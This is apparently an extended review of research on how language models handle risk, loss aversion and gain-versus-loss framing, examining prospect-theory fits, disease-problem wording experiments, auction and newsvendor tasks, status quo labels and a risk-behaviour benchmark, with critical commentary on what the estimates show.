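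The same models rated how each win or loss would feel, from −50 for very unhappy to 50 for very happy. Marks and Vollberg treat these ratings as reports a model produces when asked, and do not claim that it feels anything. When each outcome appeared in its own prompt, the ratings rose steeply for tiny amounts and then flattened. The curvature for Kimi K2.5's gains was 0.20, so the model rated a £12 win only about 2.3 times as highly as a 20p win.

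The models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses, a pattern that Marks and Vollberg call "silicon gain amplification". Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 or more at about 50 and losses of that size at about −26. People doing a similar task had rated gains and losses about equally strongly. Llama 3.1 70B was a partial exception because it rated losses more strongly than gains for amounts below about £2.

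This pattern depended on what else was in the prompt. Marks and Vollberg tested GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 in two further conditions. When the models could see their previous ratings, the curvature parameter rose to between 0.34 and 0.56. When they rated all the outcomes in one list, it rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, which is close to a straight line. In the list condition, GPT-5-nano rated gains and losses equally, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly. In a second experiment, about stock prices, the ratings were also curved when the models rated outcomes in isolation and nearly straight when they rated them in a list.

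The straight lines may be weak evidence about feelings. In 25 of its 30 runs with the list, GPT-5-nano used the amounts as ratings, giving 12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing £12. Marks and Vollberg accept these as legitimate ratings, but the model could have produced them without assessing how anything would feel. The scale could also have caused some of the flattening in the isolated ratings, because no rating can exceed 50. A symmetrical limit wouldn't explain why gains scored higher than losses, however. Marks and Vollberg haven't yet tried a wider scale.

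A choice always puts outcomes side by side, as the list does, and the preference for gains largely disappears in both. The ratings therefore don't show that models feel one way and choose another. Marks and Vollberg also tested whether a model's own ratings predicted its choices better than the amounts of money did. They found this only for Kimi K2.5 when it could see its earlier ratings, and the advantage disappeared when they fitted prospect theory separately to each run.

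One possible cause of the high ratings for gains is post-training, which may reward cheerful language. Marks and Vollberg tested this on the tenth model, Llama 3.1 405B, in its base form, before any post-training. It also rated gains more strongly than losses, at about 37 for winning £1 against −28 for losing £1. They suggest that the training text could be responsible, since people use positive words more often than negative ones. But they tested only one base model, with an older prompt that didn't state the odds, and only 62 per cent of its runs showed the pattern. The provider has since withdrawn the model.

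### How a good fit can hide a meaningless λ

The clearest example is Marks and Vollberg's stock-trading task. In three of its six conditions, the models bought the stock exactly when the possible gain was larger than the equally likely loss. Prospect theory predicted every choice correctly, with an R² of 0.99. The estimate of λ was 1.106, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.101 to 1.115, which looks like precise evidence of slight loss aversion.

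The list of amounts in the questions largely determined that figure. The models refused every bet with an equal gain and loss, so λ had to be above 1. They accepted the next most favourable bets on the list, where the gain was about 11 per cent larger than the loss, such as 10 against 9. With no curvature, any λ between 1 and 1.11 predicts the same choices. The interval is narrow because every repetition used amounts from the same list. Marks and Vollberg recognise the problem and don't interpret λ when the theory predicts at least 98 per cent of choices.

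Noisy choices can produce a misleading λ too. Suppose a model answers Wang and colleagues' 28 gain questions like an agent with α = 0.6 and no probability weighting, but picks at random in the seven mixed ones. Because θ is fixed at 1, it can't be adjusted to account for the random answers. A λ of about 1.65 fits best because it brings the predictions for the mixed questions as close as possible to 50 per cent. The model would appear moderately loss-averse even though it had ignored the losses. Those predictions would be wrong by 29 percentage points on average, but the mixed questions are only a fifth of the total, so they would add 6 points to the overall error and the fit could still pass the 20-point test.

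Something similar may have happened with the λ of 0.01 that Wang and colleagues report for two models. They describe it as a boundary value, meaning that the search stopped at the lowest λ it could try. The estimate for Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 0.01 even when words replaced the numbers in both options, although the fit was then one of the best in the study, with an R² of 0.34. Taken literally, the estimates mean that this model gives a $100 loss about the same weight as a 4-cent gain.

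The interval for λ can be narrow even when the formula fits badly. Wang and colleagues calculated their intervals by simulating new answers from the fitted formula and refitting it to them, which assumes that the formula is right. So Qwen2.5-14B's λ has a narrow interval of 1.80 to 2.01, even though its fit failed both tests.

### Weak loss aversion, or the wrong theory?

Based on the results so far, language models may weigh losses slightly more than gains, as the estimates of λ just above 1 suggest, or they may choose in a way that λ doesn't describe.

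The second reading is more convincing for the models with poor fits. Llama 4 Maverick's λ of 1.59 is within the range of human estimates, but a model that refuses good and bad gambles at similar rates isn't weighing losses against gains. Estimates for a single model can also vary widely. Wang and colleagues estimated a λ of 1.21 for Qwen2.5-32B. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, estimated 1.54 for a compressed version of the same model, and 0.80 when they asked it to play as either a man or a woman. All three loss parameters for the two personas were round numbers (0.800, 0.600 and 0.700) and were identical for both, so the fitting procedure may have become stuck.

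Comparing λ between models can be misleading even when the fits are good, because the effect of λ depends on α. An agent prefers an even chance of winning or losing money to nothing only if the gain is at least λ^(1/α) times the loss. With the 1992 estimates for students, the gain must be at least $2.51 for every dollar at risk. Qwen2.5-14B has a lower λ than those students but also a much lower α. If its estimates were reliable, it would need $3.62, making it more cautious than the students about such bets.

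For the five models that followed expected value most closely in Marks and Vollberg's main experiment, the same calculation implies that they would need a possible gain of between £1.06 and £1.14 to risk losing £1. It seems safe to say that these models show far less loss aversion than the typical student in 1992, at least for small stakes and a baseline of zero, but it isn't clear that they have any. When the gamble and the sure option had the same expected value, these five took the sure option between 62 and 86 per cent of the time. A model that maximised expected value and usually broke ties in favour of the sure option would also refuse most bets of £1 against £1. As in the stock-trading task, the least generous bets with a positive expected value offered a gain about 11 per cent larger than the loss, so few bets, if any, fell in the range where loss aversion and tie-breaking would lead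 to different choices.

Marks and Vollberg found that prospect theory fitted better than expected value for eight of the nine models, and they attribute this partly to how the models handled these ties. They didn't compare prospect theory with an expected-value rule that includes a tie-break. A few bets that are nearly tied could distinguish the two. Given an even chance of losing £10 or winning £10.50, a model with a λ of 1.1 and no curvature would refuse, while a model that follows expected value and takes the sure option only to break ties would accept.

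## The same outcomes in gain wording and loss wording

The gain and loss questions in a lottery study have different outcomes, such as winning £10 and losing £10. A wording experiment keeps the outcomes fixed, as the disease problem does, and changes only whether the prompt describes what will be kept or what will be lost. An agent that cares only about the outcomes, and reads both versions correctly, should choose the same option each time. If it doesn't, the wording may have moved its reference point, or the agent may have taken the two versions to mean different things.

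Readers may take the gain and loss wordings to describe different outcomes, which is easy to overlook when the wordings use numbers. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be saved, since it leaves out what happens to the other 400. A reader who takes it that way might expect the sure programme to save about 250 people. The same reader would take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, and might expect about 450 deaths. In both versions, the gamble leads to an average of 200 people saved and 400 deaths. This reader should therefore pick the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second, even without a reference point or any attitude to risk. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites work by the psychologist David Mandel, who found that the framing effect in the disease problem largely disappears once researchers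 allow for how people interpret the numbers.

### Six models that answered directly

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, collected 11,519 choices from models that had to answer without reasoning first. They used four topics: a disease outbreak, a company's reserve fund, a storm that threatens city equipment and a wildfire. In each, 600 units are at risk (for the fund, $600,000). The safe option keeps a third of them for certain, and the risky option keeps either all or none. For the outbreak and the storm, the chance of keeping everything is one in three. For the fund and the wildfire, the prompt describes this chance as unknown but plausibly between 10 and 50 per cent.

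Every topic had a gain version and a loss version. Before choosing, a model could open some of seven information cards, on subjects such as cost, timing and the worst case. The limit was zero, two, three or four cards. The table shows how often each model took the safe option when it had no cards, and the wording gap in percentage points at each limit. Each percentage comes from about 120 runs, and the researchers calculated the gaps from unrounded percentages.

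| Model | Safe, gain wording | Safe, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

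The models differed mostly under loss wording. With no cards, all six usually took the safe option under gain wording, but under loss wording they took it 5 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The experiment had no neutral version for comparison, so these results don't show that only loss wording moved the reference point.

A wording gap isn't always a reflection effect either. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still took the safe option more often than not under loss wording, so on average they became less cautious without becoming risk-seeking. The unknown odds may explain some of this. If an agent has α = 0.88, counts losses from 600 and assumes a 30 per cent chance of success (the middle of the range), it values a certain loss of 400 and the gamble almost exactly equally. If it assumes a lower chance, it should take the safe option. The models could therefore have gambled when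 the odds were exact and taken the safe option when they were vague.

### Why the cards narrowed the gap

All six gaps were smaller with two cards than with none. Chandramouli and Gernand are rightly cautious about the cause. Models without cards answered in one step, while models with cards first chose which to read, so the change of format may account for part of the drop. The cards also favoured the safe option. They gave the risky option later or less certain results and worse side effects, and only the Benefits card showed an advantage of gambling. A model that leaned towards the gamble under loss wording therefore read mostly reasons against it.

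The cards may also have corrected a misreading. The Worst case card for the outbreak states that 400 people are not saved under the safe option, which would correct a model that had read "200 people are saved" as at least 200. But the cards describe outcomes in both gain and loss terms, which could weaken the influence of either reference point. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The format was the same for limits of two, three and four cards, so comparisons between those limits are cleaner, though a higher limit also changes which cards a model reads. From two cards to four, the gap fell by 7 to 13 points for four models. It rose by 8 points for Qwen3 235B and by 30 for GPT-4o-mini, whose gap was larger with four cards than with none. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided in advance to treat a gap as small only if its whole 95 per cent interval lay within 10 points of zero,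 and only two of the 18 gaps with cards met that criterion.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from the loss version of the outbreak scenario, "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 took the safe option in 73 per cent of those runs and GPT-4o in 66 per cent, compared with at least 96 per cent in every other scenario. Without the outbreak, their gaps with cards were 3 points or less. The outbreak is close to the published disease problem, so the models may have been reproducing a familiar answer, or they may have reacted to the mention of deaths. Its two versions are also the least obviously equivalent, since the gain version never mentions anyone dying.

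The paraphrases don't test the "at least" reading, because no set uses "exactly" in both its gain and its loss scenarios. One paraphrase of the outbreak has "exactly 200 people" saved and one paraphrase of the storm has "exactly 400 units" lost, but they belong to different sets. The paraphrases do show that the measurements are fragile, since with no cards, changing the sentences while keeping the numbers and the frame moved a model's gap by between 7 and 50 points.

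Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the scenarios to 198 students, who could open up to four cards. When students had opened one card or none, they took the safe option 69 per cent of the time under gain wording and 49 per cent under loss wording. When they had opened more, there was no clear difference. But the students chose how many cards to open, and they always saw the outbreak and the fund first, worded as gains, then the storm and the wildfire, worded as losses. The 19-point difference (before rounding) could partly reflect the topics or their order.

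Wording affects advice as well as choices between gambles. Chandramouli and Gernand describe a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, who gave seven models high-stakes questions in which the same probability appeared as a chance of gain or a chance of loss. The recommendation changed category in about a third of the matched sets. Most changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were reversals. A reference point could produce that pattern, but so could a tendency to hedge when the wording is more alarming, as "a 10 per cent chance of dying" is compared with "a 90 per cent chance of surviving".

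### The same lottery with "lose" in front

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* is the main evidence that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are insensitive to framing, but it doesn't test different wordings of the same outcomes. It compares 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of lotteries. One pair offers a choice between an 80 per cent chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500. The "loss frame" puts the word "Lose" in front of each amount, which turns the gains into losses. The study therefore tests how choices change between gains and losses, as the lottery studies did.

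This matters for its measure of frame consistency, which is 1 minus the average of this difference:

|P(A among gains) − (1 − P(A among losses))|

A model gets full marks on this measure if it always reverses its choice when gains become losses. An agent that maximises expected payoff does this, because it takes the gamble among gains (4,000 on average against a certain 3,500) and the certain loss of 3,500 among losses. A person with a perfect reflection effect also gets full marks, by taking the certain 3,500 among gains and gambling among losses. People scored higher than the conversational models, but this doesn't show that they were less reference-dependent.

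A low score is also ambiguous, because the order of the options strongly influenced conversational models. A model that always picked the first option would choose the same lottery among gains and among losses and score zero, assuming the researchers calculated the score separately for each order, as their formula implies. Some of the apparent sensitivity to framing may be sensitivity to order.

The better evidence on reasoning models is that their choices closely matched those of an expected-payoff maximiser. The correlations were between 0.86 and 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and below 0.5 for the leading conversational models. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the researchers chose lotteries that bring out human departures from expected payoff. Pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference between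 reasoning and conversational models. For instance, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the other conversational models, while its mathematical counterpart behaved like a reasoning model.

### Fitted parameters, with odds and with histories

The researchers also presented the lotteries as histories, which are lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs with no stated odds. They fitted prospect theory to both kinds of question. Among losses, λ and choice sensitivity can't be separated, so they dropped λ and gave each model one choice sensitivity (θ) for gains and another for losses. After rescaling the payoffs, they searched for values between 0.01 and 1,000. The α and γ below are for questions with stated odds.

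| | α | γ | θ gains, odds | θ losses, odds | θ gains, history | θ losses, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 | 460 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 | 711 | 1,000 | 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.84 | 815 | 857 | 147 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 | 244 | 4.8 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181 | 149 | 11 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 27 | 42 | 2.6 | 14 |
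| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 39 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 | 7 | 7 |

The reasoning models have much higher choice sensitivity than the others. When shown histories instead of odds, all the leading models moved away from expected payoff and towards the human pattern, but the conversational models moved much further. The conversational models' figures don't establish a stable attitude to losses, however. GPT-4.1 appears consistent about gains and random about losses when it sees the odds, but consistent about losses and random about gains when it sees a history.

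We can learn even less from the estimates of α and γ. With stated odds, four parameters had to be estimated from only six comparisons (three pairs of lotteries, each in a gain and a loss version). GPT-5.1's estimated α is 0.87, which falls outside the 95 per cent interval of 1.28 to 1.35 in the paper's appendix. This can happen because very different values fit equally well. The option with the higher expected payoff ranks first in all three pairs whether α is 0.87 and γ is 0.81, α is 1.33 and γ is 1.16, or both are 1, which means no distortion. The paper advises caution about the exact values.

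### Crises, careers and a championship

Payne's results appear to contradict the claim that reasoning makes models insensitive to framing. He tested five models: GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking. The models chose between three options in realistic stories. In every story, the safe option gives 0.5 points for certain, the middle option gives a 50 per cent chance of 1 point, and the riskiest gives a 25 per cent chance of 2 points, so all three have an expected value of 0.5. Each model saw each version 25 times. The table combines the results from all five models.

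| Story | Safe option, gain version | Safe option, loss version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% | 81 |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% | 42 |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% | 30 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% | 15 |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% | −3 |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% | −6 |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% | −46 |

Payne concludes that prospect theory often anticipates the models' choices, and that military stories produce far larger effects than civilian ones. But the championship, a civilian story, had the largest effect. It is also the weakest evidence for a reference point, because its two versions describe different games. In the gain version, the score is tied with two minutes left, and the safe option guarantees a half-point lead, which looks like enough to win. In the loss version, the team is 15 points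 behind, and none of the options can close the gap. A coach who cared only about winning would therefore take the safe option when tied but have no reason to take it when 15 points down.

The career story has the same problem in reverse. Its loss version describes a declining industry with widespread layoffs, which makes a guaranteed job in a stable field worth more. The models chose that job twice as often as in the gain version. This is the opposite of the reflection effect, but it is a sensible response to the layoffs.

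The border dispute is a closer match. The options and payoffs are nearly identical in both versions, and the main difference is that the loss version describes the land as rightfully the state's own and already occupied. An agent whose reference point was full control of its territory would count anything less as a loss and accept more risk, as the models did. But a leader with no reference point might also think recovering occupied land justifies more risk than acquiring new land.

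Payne found no systematic difference between models with and without extended reasoning. In the border dispute, Claude Sonnet 4's average risk score (0 for the safest option, 2 for the riskiest) was 0.64 higher in the loss version without extended reasoning and 0.56 higher with it. According to Payne, o3 calculated the expected values correctly in about 85 per cent of its decisions in the military stories but still took more risk in the loss versions. But the comparison understates what reasoning might do, because he asked every model to write out its rationale with its decision, which let even the models without extended reasoning reason in writing.

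He then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same problem in mathematical notation, with a starting point below zero in the loss version. They reported indifference between the options in 98 and 100 per cent of runs, whichever version they saw. Payne infers that the framing effects come from language. But the notation defined the value function as V(Δ) = Δ, where Δ is the change from the starting point. This function weights equal gains and losses the same and has no curvature, so indifference was the only correct answer. The result shows that the models can follow a stated value function, but not which one they would use if the prompt didn't supply it. When Payne made them pick one option, they took the certain one every time in both versions, much like the tie-breaking that Marks and Vollberg observed.

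### Bids and school rankings

In some tasks, the best action doesn't depend on the agent's attitude to risk. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested framing in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Bidding less never lowers the price you pay, and it can lose you an item you would have been glad to buy. The four models they tested underbid by $2.67 on average.

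One version of the prompt gave the bidder an initial sum and described the possible outcomes as losses from it. With this version, the models bid $3.44 too little. With a gain version, which told the bidder that it could only gain, they bid $2.51 too little. Zhu and colleagues describe the effect of the loss version as the opposite of what a naive application of loss aversion would predict, but the prediction depends on what the bidder counts as a loss. A loss-averse bidder should bid more if it counts missing the item as the loss, but less, as these models did, if it counts the payment as the loss.

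Suppose the item is worth $20, and a bidder with λ = 2.25 and no curvature treats the item as a gain and the payment as a separate loss. It should pay at most $8.89, because a loss of $8.89 counts as much as a gain of $20. A bidder that first subtracts the price from the value counts any price below $20 as a gain, so it should bid $20 whatever its λ. The auction therefore can't measure loss aversion unless the researcher knows how the model groups its gains and losses.

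Zhu and colleagues also asked the models to rank four schools, in a system where an honest ranking is always best. Without framing, the models put 4.2 per cent of school pairs in the wrong order, and most of the gain and loss framings raised that rate. Even a strongly loss-averse agent gains nothing by misreporting its preferences, so these errors look more like distraction than loss aversion. The researchers treat the framing tests as exploratory. In the auction, the effects of framing varied between models.

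### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about reasoning arises because calculation settles the choice in one study but not in the other. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, one option always has a higher expected payoff, if sometimes only slightly, so a model that calculates has a reason to pick it in both frames. In Payne's stories, as in the disease problem, the expected values are equal, so calculation favours neither option and the story can determine the choice. The reasoning models in the two studies may therefore have been reasoning in much the same way.

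For this reason, Chandramouli and Gernand may have been too quick to exclude reasoning models on the ground that *Mind the (DH) Gap!* found them largely insensitive to framing. None of these studies had reasoning models choose between tied options while changing only the wording. They also didn't run their framing tests on the strongest models of 2026.

The gap is better established for models that answer directly. All six that Chandramouli and Gernand tested had a large gap in both the original and the mirrored scenarios. But its size depends heavily on the task. GPT-4o had a gap of 41 points with no cards and 6 points with four cards. It took the riskiest option in almost every losing championship game, but showed no difference between the gain and loss versions when they were written in mathematical notation.

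The effect of realism is harder to judge, because a realistic loss story usually contains facts that the gain story lacks, such as a 15-point deficit or widespread layoffs. These extra facts may largely explain why Payne's stories produced both the largest effect and the largest reversal. A fairer test would describe the same situation in full in both versions, including the losses already suffered, and change only the sentence that describes the options.

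### What a wording gap of zero shows

If a model has no wording gap, its choices in that task don't depend on which description it reads. This is useful to anyone who deploys it, but the model may still have a reference point. For example, it might convert "400 people will die" into "200 people will survive" and count survivors from zero in both versions. With α = 0.88, that reference point would lead it to choose the sure programme both times.

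A MaxMin agent would also show no gap between the two wordings, because its reference point is 200 survivors in both. Relative to that, the gamble is a one-in-three chance of 400 more survivors and a two-in-three chance of 200 fewer. With the usual human α and λ, the gamble is worth about −94 and the sure programme 0, so the agent chooses the sure programme under either wording.

Even if the wording moves the agent's reference point r, its choice may stay the same. If its value function has no curvature, the sure programme and the gamble are equal in value whether the agent measures outcomes from 600 deaths or from 600 people alive, whatever its loss aversion λ. An agent with a λ of 2.25 that broke ties in favour of certainty would therefore choose the sure programme under both wordings and appear indifferent to them.

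A strong preference for one option can also hide an effect. Under the choice formula used throughout, a shift in value changes the probability of a choice a lot near 50 per cent and very little near 100. Suppose loss wording divides the odds of a safe choice by about eight. A model that takes the safe option 95 per cent of the time under gain wording would take it about 70 per cent of the time under loss wording. If something else makes the safe option more attractive, so that the model takes it 99.3 per cent of the time under gain wording, the same effect lowers the share only to about 95 per cent.

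This seems to have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose gap fell from 27 points with no cards to 7 with four. But after adjusting for topic and version, Chandramouli and Gernand found that loss wording divided the odds of a safe choice by about eight in both cases. The cards may have made the safe option look better without making the model less sensitive to the wording.

Averaging across scenarios can also hide an effect. For Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, the loss version raised the average risk score by 0.56 in the border dispute and lowered it by 0.60 in the career story. These changes average close to zero, though the wording changed the model's choices substantially in both scenarios.

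## What models do when the task names no reference point

Instructions to a working AI agent often don't describe outcomes as gains or losses, as the prompts in wording experiments do. Suppose an owner tells a shop agent that a promotion could leave this month's revenue at $113,800 or $120,000. The agent could read both figures as money earned or the lower one as a shortfall from last month's $120,000, and whichever reading it adopts is its default framing.

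Researchers can look for a default framing by comparing a model's choices under neutral wording with its choices under gain and loss wording. They can also compare its usual behaviour with its behaviour when told how to treat risk, or attach the "status quo" label to different options and see whether its choices follow the label.

### Neutral wording

The most direct method is to add a neutral version to a wording experiment. For the disease problem, this version could state both how many people live and how many die in each outcome, such as exactly 200 living and exactly 400 dying under the sure programme. If a model picks the sure programme 85 per cent of the time under gain wording, 30 per cent under loss wording and 80 per cent under neutral wording, it probably treats the neutral version as a choice between gains.

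A neutral result of 57 per cent would be harder to interpret. The model might adopt the gain reading in half its runs and the loss reading in the rest, or it might use a reference point somewhere in between. Testing several neutral versions would help distinguish these possibilities. If some produced results near 85 per cent and others near 30, the model would probably be switching between the two readings.

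The method also needs a wide wording gap, and it can't classify a model that has no gap. In Chandramouli and Gernand's tests without information cards, an error of 3 points in a neutral version would have been 4 per cent of the widest gap but 11 per cent of the narrowest.

Zhu and colleagues included an unframed version of their school-ranking task, but most of the gain and loss framings raised the error rate, so the unframed results don't clearly match those from either kind of framing. Removing the story isn't enough to make a prompt neutral, since Payne's mathematical version still included the starting point and the value function.

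### Telling the model how to treat risk

An experimenter can also tell a model to be cautious or bold and see which instruction leaves its behaviour unchanged. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) did this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*. Each model played 40 sellers, who each held 60 auctions and set a reserve price between 0 and 100 before each one. The item sold only if a bidder would pay that much, and the seller then received the reserve price or the second-highest bid, whichever was higher. A seller who set a high reserve price therefore risked earning nothing.

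The models set higher prices when told to seek risk, but their prices changed little when they were told to avoid it. Feng and colleagues therefore conclude that the models are conservative by default.

The price levels partly support this. Without a risk instruction, the average reserve price was 16 for GPT-4o, 18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 27 for people. Standard auction theory gives the same profit-maximising reserve price for any number of bidders. For bidders like those in the instructions, who would pay 25 on average, that price is about 42.

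But some of the low prices look like mistakes. With only one bidder, GPT-4o set a price of about 2. A seller with r at 0 and the usual human α of 0.88 would ask for 38, and α would have to fall to about 0.12 to justify asking for 2. It seems more likely that GPT-4o set the price as if competition would push it up, which can't happen with a single bidder.

If the low prices do reflect caution, they suggest a reference point near zero. The auction never pays less than zero, so a seller who measures results from zero sees only gains, and prospect theory predicts caution. A seller who measured them from an ambitious profit target would count most as losses and take more risk by setting a higher price.

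The models showed no such caution in a second task, where they ordered newspapers before knowing demand and could lose money on unsold copies. Suppose a newspaper costs $6 and sells for $12, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. The profit-maximising order is 150, but an agent with r = 0, λ = 2.25 and no curvature would order only about 114. Without a risk instruction, the models ordered close to the profit-maximising amount. Telling them to avoid risk reduced their orders.

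Even the "uninstructed" auction prompt cast the model as a University of Michigan student in an economics experiment and asked it to maximise total profit. The risk-averse version asked for prices that would "ensure positive profits", which sets zero as the level to stay above. Similar behaviour under the two prompts therefore tells us more about how cautious the models usually are than about which reference point they use by default.

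### Moving the status quo label

In 1988, the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked people to divide a safety budget between cars and highways, and found that respondents favoured whichever split the question presented as the current one. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, repeated this with five older models. They gave each model 24 characters with set beliefs about road safety, and offered four splits of the budget, presenting each in turn as the status quo.

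All five models favoured the labelled split. If the four splits were otherwise equally attractive, the label would raise a split's share of choices from 25 per cent to about 46 per cent for GPT-4, 45 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 42 for DeepSeek, 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31 for GPT-4o. The models were also less likely to choose splits further from the labelled one.

Loss aversion could explain this. Raising the share for cars from 60 to 70 per cent takes 10 per cent of the budget away from highways, and an agent that measures from the current split may weigh that loss more heavily than the equal gain for cars. But the label also carries information, since someone presumably had a reason for the current budget. A further version could say that a clerk had drawn last year's split at random. If the models still favoured it, information would be a less convincing explanation.

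Horton and colleagues' task involves no chance, so it can't measure an attitude to risk. It also supplies a baseline by labelling one option as the status quo. To look for a default reference point, the design would need an unlabelled version to compare with each labelled version. If a model's unlabelled choices resembled those it made when an equal split was the status quo, the model might be using an equal split as its reference point.

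In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models on management decisions and found that, on average, the models preferred change to the status quo. The setting may matter, because a model might take a question about a manager's options as a hint that the manager wants to do something new.

The wording of the label matters too. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) describes games in which the prompt contained a pre-filled choice. Models were more likely to follow that choice when it was worded as an instruction and less likely when it was worded as a permission. The wording affected their choices more than which model was playing did. A model that follows a pre-filled choice may be obeying what it takes to be an instruction, without using the choice as a reference point for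 gains and losses.

### A benchmark with few stated baselines

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) removed status quo wording from the realistic scenarios in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* because naming one option as the current one can affect the choice. Their benchmark, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is the broadest evidence here on how recent models treat risk when the task doesn't label outcomes as gains or losses.

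The basic question offered a choice between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The prompt didn't give the tokens any value or set a goal. The researchers asked about each sure amount 50 times and fitted a curve to find the certainty equivalent. A model that follows expected value takes the gamble over a sure 9 tokens and can choose either option at 10. Most recent models took the sure 10, so their certainty equivalents were about 9.5, which the researchers treat as risk-neutral.

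OpenAI's full-size models moved towards this figure over time. Their certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller versions changed less regularly, but all were within half a token of neutrality by GPT-5.6.

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more likely to calculate the expected value and act on it. Their comparisons support this, since early models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning before answering. Both conditions make the calculation easier.

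The researchers tested four recent models with many versions of the question. Swapping the order of the options moved Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, and showing the sure amounts together instead of separately moved it by 1.46. Neither change affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5 was therefore the least stable of the four, although one sentence in the paper calls it the most stable.

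### Larger stakes and other people's tokens

A model that is risk-neutral over 20 tokens may still be risk-averse over large sums. In a separate test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued the smallest gamble at about 5 per cent below its expected value and the largest at about 15 per cent below. The discount rose from 10 to 24 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from zero to about 8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick valued every gamble within 4 per cent of its expected value.

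Neither of the most common human reference rules predicts this rise. An agent with r at 0 and α at 0.88 discounts all these gambles by 1.6 per cent, whatever the stakes. A MaxMin agent with the usual human α and λ discounts them all by about 22 per cent. An agent with r far below zero, as if it were counting existing savings, would be nearly neutral about small sums and more cautious about large ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's results could fit an agent like this with an α of about 0.4.

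The models could also be reproducing human caution about high stakes from their training text, or post-training could have taught them to be more careful when the stakes are higher. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest both explanations without choosing between them. Unlike the token question, this prompt did supply a baseline of zero, because it described positive amounts as wins and negative amounts as losses.

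The researchers then returned to the 20-token gamble and changed who would receive the tokens. Five of the nine models responded to the change, and the table gives their certainty equivalents.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
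| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

All five models were most cautious when choosing on behalf of a person. The prompt asked them to estimate what the recipient would want, so the lower figures may be forecasts of human caution. If so, they are reasonable forecasts, since the typical student's answer in the 1992 experiment would be 7.2 when scaled to 20 tokens.

Giving the tokens a use generally made the models more cautious. The researchers linked the final number of tokens to money for a person, or to computing power or more helpful behaviour for an AI. This produced 20 reliable changes, 18 of them towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to any of these uses.

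None of the token gambles could end in a loss. The results therefore can't show a reflection effect, even in models that have one.

### When more isn't clearly better

Most recent models also stayed close to expected value in 13 realistic scenarios on subjects such as medicine, farming and an AI system's own resources. Some appeared to ignore the story. Among replies that chose the option with the higher expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6. A model that simply maximises the expected number shows no default framing in these tasks.

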